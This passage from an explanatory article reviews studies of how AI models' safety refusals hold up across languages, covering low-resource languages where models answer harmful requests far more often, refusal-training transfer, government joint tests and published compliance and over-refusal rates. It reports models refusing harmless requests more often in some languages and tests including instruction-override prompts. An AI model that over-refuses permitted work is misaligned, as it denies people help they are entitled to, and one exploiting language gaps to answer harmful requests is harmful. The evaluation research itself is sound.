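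$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

English scored 0.356, meaning that a request was typically about 36 percent closer to requests of its own kind than to others. The lowest score, 0.046 (about 5 percent closer), came from a language in which the model complied with 87.9 percent of harmful requests. The language with 92.0 percent compliance scored 0.065.

These scores suggest that the model hardly distinguishes the two kinds of request in some languages. But the silhouette counts every direction in the state, so two groups that differ clearly in only one direction can still score close to zero.

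The compliance rates also need some caution. They come from a single older model and from machine translations, which Ivanova checked without being a native speaker of the languages. An automatic classifier judged the answers, and any answer that wasn't a refusal counted as compliance, even if it was confused or irrelevant. In a language with intermediate results, compliance was 24.7 percent, but a separate measure of successful attacks gave 16 percent.

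*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes that models encode harmful concepts without routing them to whatever produces refusals. In four African languages, harmful prompts retained less than 10 percent of the English refusal signal in most combinations of language and model.

The first half of that conclusion is less well supported. It rests on cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, but these compare literal translations with culturally adapted ones, not English prompts with their translations. Unrelated sentences can also have raw cosines that high. So the models may have failed at the first step, by not forming the same concept as in English.

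### Why poor separation makes caution expensive

A developer could respond by making the model more cautious, but this has a cost if the model can't tell harmful and harmless requests apart. Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses if the score is above a threshold $t$. Harmless requests have scores in a bell curve around 0, and harmful ones in a bell curve around $d$, both with a standard deviation of 1. With $\Phi$ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, the two error rates are

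$$\text{harmful requests answered} = \Phi(t-d), \qquad \text{harmless requests refused} = 1-\Phi(t)$$

The table shows what happens in this made-up model if translation halves the distance between the two groups.

| Language | Distance $d$ | Threshold $t$ | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Other language, same threshold | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
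| Other language, more cautious | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Other language, as safe as English | 2 | 0 | 2.3% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold for refusal makes a model answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, training has to increase the distance between the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests. A study that reports only how often a model answers harmful requests can't show which change occurred, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

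*IndicSafe* (2026) found that, across 12 South Asian languages, some models refused too many harmless prompts while others failed to flag unsafe text. The safety judgments agreed across languages for only 12.8 percent of prompts. If that figure requires agreement in all 12 languages, occasional errors adding up could explain it, as with factual questions. A model that gave its usual response 84 percent of the time in each language would score about the same.

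### Training in one language and testing in twelve

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether refusal training in one language also protects a model in other languages. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to remove refusals, so that any protection would come from the new training.

Their training data consisted of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer. For a request $x$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$, it minimises

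$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(r \mid x)}{\pi_0(r \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(h \mid x)}{\pi_0(h \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_0$ those of the model before training. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the two may diverge, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the training examples are all in English, the formula rewards nothing in Polish or Latvian, so any improvement in those languages has to come from what the model shares between languages.

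The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The researchers count English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource languages and the other six as low-resource.

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
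| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that English training alone is not enough. After English training, the larger model gave harmful answers to 0.05 percent of requests in English but 19.8 percent in the least protected language. But the table also shows that English examples alone removed about 87 percent of the larger model's harmful answers in the low-resource languages. That would be very hard to explain if the model handled each language separately.

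Training on all 12 languages reduced the remaining harmful answers much further, though it also used 12 times as many examples as training on English alone. The number of examples probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. Training on six languages instead of one used six times as many examples and lowered the rate of harmful answers in the low-resource languages from 9.1 to 5.2 percent, while expanding from six languages to 12 lowered it to 0.8 percent with only twice as many examples.

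The smaller model seems to show the opposite. It gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages after training in English than after training on all 12 languages. But English training also made it much less likely to answer in the user's language, and in four of the languages the drop was nearly 40 percent. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that forcing such a model to stay in the user's language can make it less safe. Perhaps the model refuses more reliably when it answers in English.

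OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to no more than 2 percent of requests in any of the 12 languages, but it almost always refused with the same English sentence. The model evidently detects harmful requests in all of them, even though its refusal would be of little use to someone who can't read English.

When the smaller model received refusal training only in English, it gave harmful answers to at most 6.2 percent of requests in any language. After training only in one of the languages with the least text, it gave harmful answers to 8.1 percent of requests in that language and 35 percent of requests in English. The effect of refusal training therefore spreads more easily from a well-represented language to a poorly represented one than the other way round.

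Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that safety carries over better between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, but their figures don't clearly support this. After training in Spanish, 1.9 percent of answers in Portuguese were harmful, compared with only 0.4 percent after training in English. After training in Portuguese, 13.9 percent of answers in Italian were harmful, although the two languages are closely related.

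All these tests used the same categories of harm and styles of request as the training, so they show how refusals transfer between languages but not whether they extend to unfamiliar kinds of harm. The training reduced general knowledge only slightly. The larger model's average score on a multilingual exam fell from 73.0 to 72.7 percent after training on all 12 languages. However, the exam was multiple-choice, so it would reveal little about whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

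### Joint tests by government institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports joint tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. Both models still had their developers' safety training. AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran the tests. The exercise is older than the paper's date suggests, since an Australian government page about it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), first appeared in February 2025.

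The test had about 700 prompts, including some harmless ones, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results.

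These gaps are far smaller than those in Ivanova's study. The tests differ in nearly every respect, but one likely reason is that the institutes mostly chose languages with many speakers and a fair amount of text. In one language, the two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same category of harm.

English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, English answers were acceptable less often than answers in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The institutes tested only some of the prompts in Cantonese. When only one of a model's English and Cantonese answers to a prompt was acceptable, it was about equally likely to be either one. Most of these differences came from what the models wrote rather than how annotators judged it.

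An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so some of the gap between languages may reflect the model's poor writing. Annotators found more meaningless and off-topic answers in languages with less training text. Other measures have the opposite bias, since gibberish can count as safe if it contains nothing harmful. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed alternative answers. This separates the model's preferences from its ability to write, but it doesn't show what a user would receive.

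Using another language model as the judge introduces errors. In six of the ten languages, the automatic judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5 percent of answers, and in one of them on 18.9 percent. Most often, the judge accepted an answer containing harmful information because it began with a warning. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be indirect because a blunt "no" would be impolite, so a test that looks for a standard refusal phrase could miss them.

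### Commercial models in 2026

Models are not always less safe in languages with less text. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) examined 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Koyejo uses a statistical model to separate four influences that a simple failure rate combines. In a simple version of such a model, the probability $p$ of a safe response to request $i$ in language $l$ would follow

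$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \beta_i - \gamma_l - \tau_{il}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general robustness and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the request, neither of which depends on language. $\gamma_l$ is the difficulty of processing the language, and $\tau_{il}$ is any additional gap for that request in that language. Two languages can have the same failure rate but need different remedies, because a model may handle one of them poorly throughout and fail on only a few requests in the other.

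Translation quality generally had little to do with the gaps, but native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the largest gaps for single requests. Given one safe and one unsafe response in a language that was not in its training data, the statistical model ranked them correctly 87.5 percent of the time. Much of what makes a request difficult for these models is therefore the same across languages, which is consistent with the hopeful argument.

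Failures in low-resource languages are still not rare. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models and found that, on average, 21.9 to 44.4 percent of answers in these languages were unsafe, even though the same model had handled the same requests safely in English. Poor translations may explain some of the differences between languages, and the models' ranking changed with the method of calculation.

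Some developers publish results by language. In February 2026, Anthropic reported the following rates for Claude Opus 4.6, in percent:

| | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Korean | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.37 | 1.09 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 1.06 |

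English had the highest rate of harmful answers. Arabic and Hindi had the lowest, but Claude refused harmless requests in these languages nearly three times as often as in English. Claude seems to be slightly more cautious in Arabic and Hindi, but about as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as it is in English. This doesn't explain the Russian results, which had fewer harmful answers than English without more unnecessary refusals.

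All these rates are very low, but the test was easy. Anthropic described it as nearly saturated and wrote a harder one, which it ran only in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, refused 8.5 percent of the harmless requests in the harder test, compared with 0.09 percent in the standard multilingual test. Differences between languages might also appear only with harder requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers the same seven languages but gives only combined results. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), 94.67 percent of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless. On Anthropic's website, where the model has a system prompt, 99.53 percent were harmless. The model refused none of the harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34 percent of them on the website.

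These figures aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic has since changed the test. Combined results can hide a weakness in one language. If each language had the same number of prompts, a 5.3 percent failure rate could mean that the model failed on 5.3 percent of prompts in each of the seven languages, or on 37 percent in one and none in the others. Anthropic attributes most of the decline from its previous model to one topic, illegal substances, and says its grading was deliberately strict. The improvement on the website shows that a model's instructions can greatly affect the results, but not whether they help equally in every language.

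### What improves protection

Training on more languages is the remedy with the clearest evidence, but it is expensive to repeat for every language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) therefore targets parts of the model that contribute to safety in several languages. Training only on high-resource languages had uneven results. On one multilingual test, the share of harmful answers fell to 1.16 percent for Gemma-2-9B but only to 5.88 percent for Qwen3-8B. On another test, 23.39 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers were still harmful. Adding text in other languages made the transfer of safety between languages more stable. The paper also reports that the training did not cause excessive refusals.

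*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) generates paired training data in many languages and requires the harmful intent to survive both translation and adaptation to local culture. Without such a check, mistranslation may make a harmful request harmless, and the model then learns to refuse something it should answer. The same error in a test would make a sensible answer look like a safety failure.

Developers also need to test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in every language they support, to measure how often the additional caution causes unnecessary refusals. According to the paper, a recent multilingual test of this kind, MORBench, leaves out low-resource languages. Poor separation would make unnecessary refusals most likely in those languages.

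The right response to some requests depends on the place, so identical refusal rates in every language are not quite the right goal. In the joint exercise, some Cantonese prompts meant to test misuse were no longer valid when Canadian annotators applied Canadian law. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture and adding material originally written in the language.

Separate filters that check requests or answers can catch some of what the main model misses. One filter, PolyGuard, covers 17 languages. But a filter helps less if it has the same weaknesses as the model. If the filter and the model each miss 10 percent of harmful requests and their errors are unrelated, 1 percent get past both, but in a language where each misses half, 25 percent do. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that PolyGuard and another filter, Llama Guard, noticeably disagreed about which requests were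 unsafe, and kept only those that both had flagged. A developer who relies on a filter has to test both the filter and the model in each language.

Models that use tools need further checks, because they can act on a request or retrieve more text before they write an answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) recommends using separate safeguards for each of these stages and testing them in other languages as well as English.
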